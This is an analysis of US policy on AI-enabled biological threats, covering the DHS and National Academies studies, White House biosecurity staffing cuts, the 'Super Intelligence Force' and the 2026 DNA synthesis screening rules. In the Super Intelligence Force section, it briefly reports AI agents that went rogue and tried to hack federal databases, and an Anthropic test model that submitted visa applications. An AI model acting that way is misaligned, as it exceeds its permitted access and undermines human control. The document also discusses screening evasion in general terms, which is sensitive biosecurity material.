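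The report's warnings were mostly about what could happen. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a passage about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct" attacks. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department thought weak rules and enforcement, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. It also worried that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone make parts of a weapon unnoticed.

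Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that the department found high failure rates and invented answers in some chemical and biological models but expected accuracy to improve. Axios also presents the department's report as a warning about open models, which anyone can download. But Callahan said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that open models were not the report's focus and that she cared more about what data went into a model.

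Her public comments were less alarming than the headlines. On the podcast she said that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that working on the report had left her less worried than before. She told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. But AI's help was still mostly limited to information. She told GZERO that physically creating a weapon "remains hard" and that the risk of AI helping someone overcome that difficulty was three to five years away. She gave no measurements in these interviews, and the models she was describing are now several generations old.

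FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* says that many of the report's proposals aimed to build consensus on chemical and biological threats among the national security, public health and animal health communities. Defense One describes a second aim, consensus among regulatory agencies on how to manage AI in chemical and biological research, and officials could achieve either aim without the other.

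Homeland Security also wanted agencies to adopt common guidance on what to classify. Without it, one agency might publish what another treats as secret, and the two would struggle to discuss the same evidence. The department proposed adding AI to the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy and to three existing national security memorandums.

A recommendation to build consensus implies that the agencies did not have one in early 2024, but not that they were quarrelling. The press accounts don't identify any two departments that disagreed. The differences Callahan described in most detail were between companies, some of which had hired chemists and biologists to test their models while others relied on their ordinary safety teams. She said her office had taken its findings around the other agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly." This gave any department that objected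 a chance to say so, but that kind of process can also remove objections from the final text.

### Existing laws first

Biden had asked for recommendations on regulation. Homeland Security told him the country had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development, according to FedScoop. But Callahan said her department was not asking for new powers "in the first instance."

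She wanted to begin with the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023, and to give the companies clearer standards for carrying them out. If the government needed to act against someone, it could use existing laws on exports, foreign investment, intellectual property and privacy, and would go to Congress only after finding gaps. She cited the view of her boss, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, that regulation reacts to problems and cannot keep up with new threats.

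Callahan called the spread of legal powers across agencies both a strength and a weakness, because the government could approach a problem from several directions but had no unified front. The strength is easier to see with companies than with terrorists. One of her examples was using copyright law against a person who exploited protected material to create a biological threat, but such a case would probably come too late to matter. She also accepted that existing law might not be enough for one of her proposals, a "safe harbor" from prosecution for people who report dangerous discoveries.

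She drew her argument for standards from her earlier work on online advertising. In the early 2000s that industry regulated itself under loose principles with no real enforcement, and she said the result was a race to the bottom. She concluded that AI companies needed clear and consistent guidance. Her example supports having a regulator at least as well, because better guidance would not have provided enforcement.

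The office also had a reason to present the problem as one that needed its expertise, because it faced possible closure while it was working on the report. Callahan said on the podcast that the report demonstrated the office's value. But her reassurances about the present danger make it hard to accuse her of exaggerating.

### What the National Academies concluded

On June 21, 2024, the day the Homeland Security report became public, officials from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and OSTP briefed the National Academies committee and asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee published its study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025.

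The committee studied biological design tools, mainly whether they could help someone design an agent that would spread from person to person. It left out general chatbots, used no classified information, and wrote that its study was "not intended to be a threat assessment."

The committee considered three tasks of increasing difficulty. Existing tools could design toxins, some of which might evade DNA screening, but the harm would probably be local. The tools might also predict some of the features that make a known pathogen more virulent, though sparse data and the complexity of biology limited them. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so. The tools helped most with ideas and designs, and did not necessarily make a design easier to produce physically.

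Because these limits could change, the National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy in which Defense and the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce body since renamed CAISI, would watch for particular developments and respond when they appeared. If scientists established clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, for example, officials would test whether AI models could use those links to design a more harmful virus. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess the risk of bioweapons.

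New data would often be the earliest sign of a coming AI capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 known structures, so a large new dataset of the right kind might signal another advance.

This strategy has held up better than the finding about viruses, which the later Evo work made partly out of date. That work also comes close to meeting the condition about new viruses, so an official following the strategy would have known to assess the weapons risk next. The strategy's weakness is that it depends on someone watching for such developments.

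### Disagreement, or different questions

| | Homeland Security report | National Academies study |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mainly chemical and biological, with nuclear and radiological left to Energy | Biological only, mainly agents that could spread widely |
| AI systems | General chatbots and specialist tools | Tools trained on biological data, without general chatbots |
| Evidence | Consultations with developers, allies, academics and other agencies | Published research and expert presentations, nothing classified |
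| Period | Present and near future | Capabilities at the time, with future developments to watch for |
| Sensitive data | Criteria for excluding or protecting some of it | More public data for training, with monitoring |

Homeland Security's statement that AI was lowering the barriers to an attack is compatible with the National Academies' statement that no AI tool could design a virus. Homeland Security was mostly describing easier access to knowledge, including through chatbots, and its possible consequences, while the National Academies were describing what specialist software could design in late 2024. On the questions both studies addressed, their estimates were close. Both found the tools unreliable, and both Callahan and the committee regarded physical production as a serious obstacle.

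Neither study could settle how high an AI-enabled attack should rank against natural disease or other weapons. Biden had not asked either group to make that comparison, and the National Academies had explicitly declined to assess the threat.

The studies did disagree about restricting data. Homeland Security wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive information, such as sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that could be used to train AI. The National Academies warned that leaving such data out might weaken models for designing vaccines, and urged agencies to fund more public training data.

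Jason McLellan, whose research on viral proteins contributed to Covid-19 vaccines, had told the committee how restrictions can backfire. Researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to design an mpox vaccine had to wait several weeks for permission because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. A delay like that could be harmful in an outbreak, but this one resulted from a company restricting its own tool, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if an agency withheld data.

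Even then, Callahan favoured a compromise in which specialist databases would check customers' identities, letting vaccine researchers in while making access harder for others. Judd (2026) has since called for a federal system of managed access on similar lines. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), proposes that the Energy Department run a central data system with built-in access controls.

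Even the dispute over data was not between Homeland Security and Defense. Defense helped pay for the National Academies study, but the National Academies state that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect its funders' views. So most of the apparent disagreement arose because the separate studies asked different questions. The separate studies may also have hidden some real disagreement, because nobody asked both departments the same question and published the answers.

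There were good reasons to divide the work. The Department of Energy knows the most about nuclear weapons, and an outside committee can contradict a department without risking its budget. But the two studies overlapped very little on chatbots, the systems that worried much of the public, so neither could do much to check the other's findings about them.

### Who was to combine the answers

Homeland Security reported to the president. The National Academies study was to go to the Secretary of Defense, the National Security Advisor and three other officials. Biden's instructions for the two studies did not assign anyone to reconcile them. The closest thing to a joint answer was a national security memorandum on AI that White House officials prepared with the departments. Biden issued it in October 2024, almost five months before the National Academies published their findings.

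The memorandum, White House (2024), put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing for biological risks. For classified tests, it made the National Security Agency responsible for cyber threats and Energy for nuclear ones. It named no equivalent lead for biology, but required Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to write a joint roadmap for classified testing, in consultation with Defense.

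That may mean officials could not agree on a lead agency. A more innocent explanation is that classified biological tests are sensitive, and the memorandum required safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

Several of Homeland Security's ideas also reappeared in the memorandum, including testing models before release, screening orders to cloud laboratories and developing standards for publishing biological models. The deadlines for the biological work all fell between April 2025 and April 2026, after Biden had left office and President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110.

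The Homeland Security report's recommendations were never binding, so the revocation did not cancel any rules in the report. Callahan's office had planned to pursue the recommendations through coordination groups led by the White House, so they depended on the president's support and on staff to do the work. The White House later cut its biosecurity staff, and Homeland Security broke up parts of its biological work. The National Academies recommendations came out about two months after the revocation, so the administration that had commissioned them could not act on them.

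In April 2026 Judd was still describing US biological data as highly siloed and arguing for a new framework to govern it, which suggests that neither study's proposals on data had led to a settled federal system.

Callahan's preference for existing law fared better. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the later Executive Order 14409 broadly continued to rely on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. The order concentrated on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but the two administrations were closer on whether to regulate than the revocation suggests.

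## The White House biosecurity staff, cut in 2025 and partly rebuilt in 2026

In 2025 the White House lost most of the staff who could have carried Homeland Security's recommendations forward, according to former officials. Their loss weakened the part of the government where departments would normally discover and address disagreements, though it is not evidence that any two departments disagreed.

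### What a coordinating staff does

A coordinating staff helps departments agree on policy, though it has no laboratories and usually cannot give them orders. Suppose Homeland Security wants to keep a set of viral sequences out of public databases, and NIH wants to publish it. A White House official meets with both, along with any other department that has a stake, and drafts a policy. The departments send back changes, and the official looks for wording they can all accept. If there is none, she sets out the options in a short paper and takes it to more senior people, and if necessary to the president. After the decision, she checks that each department does its part on time. Without her, the two could follow opposite policies for years without having to argue about it.

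She also needs to understand the science so she can tell whether a department's objection is technically sound or only meant to protect its authority. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, gives an example from his time under Biden. In 2023 he learned from the Situation Room that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

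Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person spread would be the trigger for action. They worked with health officials to get data from emergency rooms near the village, compared it with earlier years and found no unusual rise. This is Panjabi's own account of a night when he turned out to be right, but it shows how a security official with a decision to make can get an answer from health data within hours if someone in the building knows whom to call and what to ask for.

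He complains that nobody has agreed on similar triggers for AI and biology, and he proposes three. One is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that previously required expert judgement. Another is an order for an AI-generated "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs them with measures such as independent testing of models before release and wider screening at DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories.

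The National Academies had recommended a similar if-then strategy in March 2025. Both strategies are hard to carry out because the warning signs would appear in different places. CAISI might see the first, a DNA supplier the second and a university laboratory the third. Someone has to collect the reports and have the authority to declare that a trigger has been met.

Biden addressed his October 2024 memorandum on AI, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, to the heads of several intelligence agencies and to the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a White House office created to lead the response to major outbreaks. Health expertise therefore had a formal route into a policy written mainly for the security agencies.

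### From as many as 30 people to none

By the end of Biden's term, the White House had a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people, three former officials told the Washington Post in an August 2026 report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. They and a fourth former official said the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office, amid cuts and reorganisations. Three of the four said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

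A small, changing group filled in. According to the former officials, it included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor who had previously advised the White House's medical staff. The missing clearance would have mattered a good deal, because much of the evidence about foreign weapons programmes is secret and the fellow couldn't have read it or chaired meetings about it.

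The White House also removed everyone from the pandemic office. Two of the former officials said it closed a National Security Council unit for health security, and that reorganisations broke up the parts of ODNI and Homeland Security responsible for biological threats. The government therefore lost the people who would have asked for a joint assessment of the threat, and at about the same time it probably lost some of those who would have written it.

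The four former staff members have an obvious reason to think their work was important, and they are unnamed because they feared professional retaliation. But three of them had served under both Trump and Biden, which makes partisanship alone a less likely explanation for their view. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, expressed a similar view under his own name, saying the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared.

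The White House did not dispute the numbers. An official told the newspaper by email that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for over a year. The official pointed to the AI Action Plan of summer 2025 but did not address the questions about staff. Other outlets, including The Jerusalem Post, took their figures from the same report, so they do not independently confirm them.

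The two figures also measure slightly different things. The first counts 30 people "focused on" biological security, while the second counts only people who worked on nothing else, and finds none. An official who spent half the week on biosecurity might be included in the first count but would not be in the second. The drop was therefore probably less complete than "from 30 to none" suggests, though it would take many half-time officials to make up for a team of that size.

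The loss of staff may have contributed to the delay in the DNA screening policy, but the former officials make a stronger case that it made policy less durable. One who recently worked on outbreak policy said the administration had damaged its ability to make policy with "staying power", because experts are there to explain the trade-offs to political leaders. A scientist who had worked for both administrations said that continuity suffers at every change of president and that this one was "very disruptive" for biosecurity. By that account, the disruption came from the change of administration rather than from a dispute between agencies.

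### Whether the old structure was worth keeping

The Atlantic Council published a partial defence of the reorganisation in September 2026. It points out that presidents have organised this work differently since at least Woodrow Wilson's response to the 1918 influenza, and cautions against treating every reorganisation as a loss of preparedness. Its main argument is that keeping the pandemic office separate had divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefence, which sat in the National Security Council (NSC). The Trump administration brought the two together by moving the pandemic functions into the NSC.

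In 2018, the first Trump administration gave HHS the leadership of its new biodefence strategy, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration unveils biodefense strategy*. Biden transferred oversight to his national security adviser four years later, and his administration then ran a pandemic office alongside the National Security Council. Each arrangement favours some officials' view of the threat, because health officials will tend to focus on outbreaks and security officials on enemies, for the same reasons that their departments already rank the threat differently.

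There is a good case for having one White House office handle both natural and human-caused outbreaks. With two offices, if a cluster of strange illness appears and nobody knows whether it is natural, each could start its own response or wait for the other.

But a merger helps only if the merged body has enough staff. The Atlantic Council defends the new structure but not the cuts. It writes that the determination to reduce staff has left the White House with fewer officials to handle biological events and "does not serve President Donald Trump well," and it wants more biodefence staff on the National Security Council. The administration's own actions also weaken the case for the merger. According to the former officials, the administration closed the National Security Council's health security unit, the natural home for the pandemic work, and in spring 2026 it brought back the separate office.

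### What happened to the money

White House staff numbers are a poor guide to how the departments were using their much larger budgets. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank on security policy, examined those budgets in two analyses that The Philadelphia Inquirer summarised. In the first, it compared Trump's most recent budget request with his administration's rhetoric on biosecurity and concluded that the proposed funding did not match. In the second, it found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration was proposing further cuts.

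The newspaper gives no dollar amounts, so the summary doesn't show how slight the decline was. The Council on Strategic Risks adds that cuts and reorganisations have restricted or ended important programmes while "clouding budgetary transparency." The same problem affects the Council's own totals, because it can be hard to tell a programme that was cut from one that moved to another office under a new name.

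Taken at face value, the figures suggest that in 2025 the White House cut its coordinators far more deeply than the departments cut their programmes. Saving money cannot have been the main reason. At an assumed $250,000 per person, the team of 30 would have cost $7.5 million a year, less than 0.04 per cent of the roughly $20 billion that Nabi counts for pandemic preparedness in 2024.

The administration was also directing some money toward biological threats. It included their early detection and attribution among its national science and technology challenges, Skinner reported for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. The Pentagon said it was on track to commit over $200 million to these challenges in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The list also includes biomanufacturing, childhood cancer, drug discovery and chronic disease, so the totals don't show how much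 will go to biological threats. Even a large share would fund research, and the government would still need someone to settle disagreements between departments.

### The return of the pandemic office

The White House revived the pandemic office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to The Jerusalem Post. Neither newspaper reports how many people now work there. A natural outbreak prompted the revival, so it is weak evidence of new concern about AI, although the office would presumably be involved if an engineered pathogen caused a major outbreak.

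The National Security Council's role in AI policy was uncertain at about the same time. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* found that the AI security executive order gave the council no role. But a separate presidential memorandum named the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, to review several documents before publication, including a joint AI security strategy. Rubio has the authority to settle disputes between departments, but he is also secretary of state and has less time for them, so he depends more than most advisers on staff who can narrow the question first.

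### The August initiative

Officials' interest in regulating AI grew in spring 2026, when new models proved able to hack into computer networks. The alarm was mostly about hacking, but it seems to have drawn attention to biological risk as well. OpenAI gave a series of briefings on biological risk to the White House and half a dozen agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites an August Politico report that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top HHS official.

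The initiative very probably covers biology, because the newspaper lists it among signs that officials are paying more attention to the dangers, in an article about biological threats. The choice of a health official also suggests this. The summary does not give the initiative's name, powers or deadlines. The initiative is unusual in combining cyber officials' recent experience of dealing with AI companies about dangerous capabilities with HHS's knowledge of biology. Neither the 2023 executive order's assignments nor a purely cyber-led effort would have brought the two together.

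### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence." Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

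The announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), doesn't mention biology or health. It includes a promise to work with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), the decision came after a series of episodes in which AI agents went rogue and tried to hack into federal databases.

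The Super Intelligence Force took on biosecurity through the charter it adopted at its first official meeting on October 15. Press accounts list biosecurity among the charter's areas of focus, along with finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The Force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, "biosecurity and dual-use applications", meaning work that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and the control of models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

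The Force is explicitly responsible for biosecurity and has much more direct access to the president than an ordinary coordinating staff. If Homeland Security and NIH disagreed about viral sequences, Clayton could take the question directly to Wiles or Trump. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to ignore the Force's decisions.

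Its weakness on this subject is a lack of expertise, since none of the four leaders comes from a health or science agency. Press accounts name the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission as partners. Those lists are incomplete, so HHS may be involved, but no published account gives it a leading role. According to the former officials, the office Clayton runs also broke up its own biological threat staff.

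The advisory council might supply some of the missing knowledge. The January 2025 order that re-established it named as co-chairs Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser (Zeitzer, 2026, *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*). Kratsios's office drafts the federal rules on dangerous research and DNA screening, so he knows the subject well and has a stake in the conclusions. Sacks is also an outside participant in the Force, so if he still co-chairs the council, he will help write a report for a body he advises.

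| Body | Its job, as publicly described | Are AI and biology in its remit? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Houses biodefence; its head reviews the joint AI security strategy | It handles both subjects, but no account describes a combined task | Atlantic Council; Horizon Launchpad |
| Pandemic office | Leads the response to major outbreaks | Biology yes; no reported AI task since its revival | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
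| August 2026 initiative | Brings together the White House cyber office and a senior HHS official | Very probably, judging by its members and how the press describes it | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy | Yes, in the reported charter | Hindustan Times |
| Council of science advisers | Writes the Force's report on AI risks | Yes, as one of three subjects | Gold |

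No public document specifies which of these bodies prevails if they disagree. The cyber office may link them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Clayton jointly run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Panjabi notes that the accord calls for companies to strengthen internal controls on biosecurity, among other risks. If the August initiative belongs to Cairncross's office, the same people would be handling both the initiative and the accord, but that is an inference.

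The Force must report to the president within 120 days of its charter's adoption, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. However, the charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security failures. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. She is right that it is fragile, since a later president could disband it as easily as Trump emptied the pandemic office. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* described Clayton as responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", a phrase broad enough to include a biological attack.

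Michael has the most concrete task so far, which is to build a system for AI laboratories to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues." Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Tricking a chatbot into helping with a pathogen would count as a jailbreak, so the system could catch some biological misuse. But the White House describes it as a channel for AI laboratories. A DNA supplier would be the first to see Panjabi's second trigger, an order for dangerous DNA, and the announced plans don't give suppliers a way to report to the Force.

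## Screening orders for synthetic DNA: from the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

DNA suppliers have screened for dangerous orders since the mid-2000s, and few people in Washington object. AI companies, DNA manufacturers, biologists and senators from both parties have asked for stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. No other measure against AI-enabled biological threats has such broad support. In May 2025 President Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the federal rules, but the new policy took 18 months. The delay is therefore a good case for studying what besides opposition holds up federal policy.

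### From order to delivery

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually orders it online, sending the supplier the sequence as text. The supplier builds the molecule from nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, and ships it. Screening takes place before the supplier makes anything.

Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is linked to a harmful pathogen, specialists at the company review the order, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The company also looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use. It then fills, delays or rejects the order.

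Suppose a university team working on a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's screening software should flag the order because the gene comes from that virus. The supplier confirms that the team exists and works on vaccines, then sends the DNA. If a person with no institution and no explanation orders the same gene, the supplier should refuse. The sequence check gives the same result both times, so the decision depends on what the supplier can learn about the buyer.

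A supplier that receives a suspicious order reports it to the authorities and keeps a record. Reporting lets the FBI compare orders across many companies, each of which sees only its own customers. Records matter most if an attack happens anyway, because investigators could then find out who bought what.

Screening costs money. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes that it delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. A competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has a common screening protocol, but its members can only ask one another to comply, as Gammack points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He has a commercial interest in rules that would impose the same costs on his rivals, but his description of the incentives is persuasive, and the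 White House now accepts it.

### How voluntary advice became a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups responded first, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the practices that followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

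The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led the federal work on screening at first. It published draft guidance in November 2009, received 22 responses and issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, on October 13, 2010. The guidance was voluntary and applied only to companies selling double-stranded DNA. It recommended that they check the customer and the sequence, and follow up when either raised a concern.

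Thirteen years later HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, published a much broader version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The new guidance was still only advice, but it included RNA and addressed customers and resellers as well as manufacturers. It recommended that everyone who transfers a sequence of concern verify the recipient and keep a record. It also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* says the manufacturers of these machines should identify dangerous sequences before the machines make them.

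President Biden signed his order on AI 17 days after HHS published that guidance. The order told agencies that fund life science to make screening a condition of funding, and it put OSTP in charge of the rules, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. HHS had just finished the most thorough federal guidance on screening when the White House took over making it enforceable. No public document shows HHS objecting. A White House office was also better placed to write the rules, since they had to cover grants from many departments and HHS could not set terms for the others.

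OSTP released its framework on April 29, 2024. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had to attest that they screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met basic information security rules, according to the summary in *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

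An attestation is a company's own statement that it complies. CDC drafted a form for this, but suppliers could attest in other ways. They could also choose their own screening software, applying NIST standards where these existed, so an honest supplier with poor software could meet the terms.

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

Parts of the framework took effect on April 26, 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide for suppliers and customers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to revise or replace the framework by early August.

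The Biden and Trump administrations wanted almost the same kind of screening. When OSTP announced the framework in 2024, it said it wanted suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable screening mechanisms" (*Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2024). Trump's order also called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quoted that passage with strong approval. The main change was that OSTP now had to add enforcement, as the American Enterprise Institute noted in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

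The August deadline passed without a new framework. The health department's page on the subject, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the existing framework and that an update would follow. EBRC was still sending OSTP advice in November. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff asked OSTP whether it or other agencies were considering tighter rules, and what further legal authority it needed from Congress. His questions suggest that, ten months after the deadline, OSTP had told him very little (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

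Congress had meanwhile given the Director of National Intelligence 90 days from December 18, 2025 to set a policy for the intelligence agencies' own purchases, under the U.S. Code section *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production of synthetic DNA*. Judging by its title, the law concerns where the DNA is made, while screening concerns what the DNA could do and who is buying it, so an intelligence agency could comply with one policy but not the other.

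It was also unclear what suppliers had to do in the meantime. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, wrote that the administration had "nixed" the 2024 framework, but the lawyer Ashwin Ram treated it as still in force. He pointed out in early October 2026 that a stricter standard would start on October 13, the third anniversary of the HHS guidance.

Under that standard, suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. HHS (2023) had recommended expanding screening, as knowledge improved, to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The change is sensible but hard to carry out, because looking up a name on a list is far easier than judging a biological function. The government had promised guidance before the deadline. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No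 Clear Playbook* that the guidance had not appeared by October 2.

The White House published the replacement policy on November 5, a little over three weeks after the stricter standard was due to begin.

### What the new policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) applies to organisations that receive federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers", companies the government has listed as meeting its standards.

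To qualify, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that under the 2024 framework, suppliers examined sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 50 nucleotides is the length of an order and 200 is the length of the piece that the software examines.

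NIST will write the standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers, posing as an adversary to see what gets through. This testing is the largest improvement on the old framework, under which suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

The rules for benchtop machines are stricter too. The 2024 framework covered their sale, so a manufacturer had to know who was buying one. Under the new policy, the machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

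The policy carries the penalties in Trump's order, including liability under the False Claims Act and up to five years without federal funding. One researcher's violation can count against an entire university. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and are due to be in full force in October 2027. Once they are, the policy will also replace the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an article by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff in compliance.

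### Who does what now

| Task | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the screening standard | OSTP set broad terms; suppliers chose their own software and used NIST standards where available | NIST |
| Checking compliance | Suppliers attested for themselves | NIST verifies screeners and tests both screeners and suppliers |
| Listing approved suppliers | Suppliers issued their own attestations | HHS, in coordination with the Agriculture Department |
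| Receiving reports of suspicious orders | FBI, from suppliers | Federal authorities such as the FBI, from screeners and suppliers |
| Enforcing the rules on buyers | Research funders, through grant conditions | Research funders, with explicit penalties and the False Claims Act |

NIST gained the most authority. It used to supply optional standards, and now it writes compulsory ones and decides which screeners are good enough. HHS, which issued the screening guidance in 2010 and 2023, now keeps a list whose contents depend heavily on NIST's work.

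The evidence that Commerce and HHS competed for this role is weak. The move towards NIST began under Biden, whose framework already deferred to NIST's standards. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a screening programme that was running before the new policy came out, and the Congressional Research Service reports that NIST was already working with outside groups to improve the standards. Writing software test procedures is also ordinary work for a standards institute but unusual for a health department, so HHS may have been glad to give it up.

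The division could still cause trouble later. Suppose NIST's testers find a listed supplier letting dangerous orders through. HHS, which keeps the list, would have a reason to give the company time to fix the problem, because the supplier's customers might include hundreds of NIH-funded laboratories in the middle of experiments. The FBI might want the company removed immediately. Officials have until October 2027 and can settle this in advance with a written procedure.

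Research funders such as NIH would also have to punish the universities they exist to support. Stopping all of a large university's funding over one purchase would damage a lot of unrelated research. A penalty that severe may deter people even if it is never used, but it may also make officials reluctant to open a case.

Money is the more immediate problem, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. A supplier cannot qualify without a NIST-verified screener. If NIST has verified none by the time the purchasing rule takes effect, federally funded researchers will have nobody to buy from,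 and the White House will almost certainly have to postpone the rule.

### Why it took fifteen months longer than planned

The White House has not publicly explained why it missed its deadline. Outsiders can test four possible reasons against what is known, and more than one may be true.

The closest thing to an official explanation is the White House's complaint about technical defects in the Biden framework. The complaint was partly right, because a rule that lets each supplier choose its own software and certify itself is weak. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that AI-designed sequences have also exposed gaps in screening software, which companies had patched before the findings appeared in October 2025.

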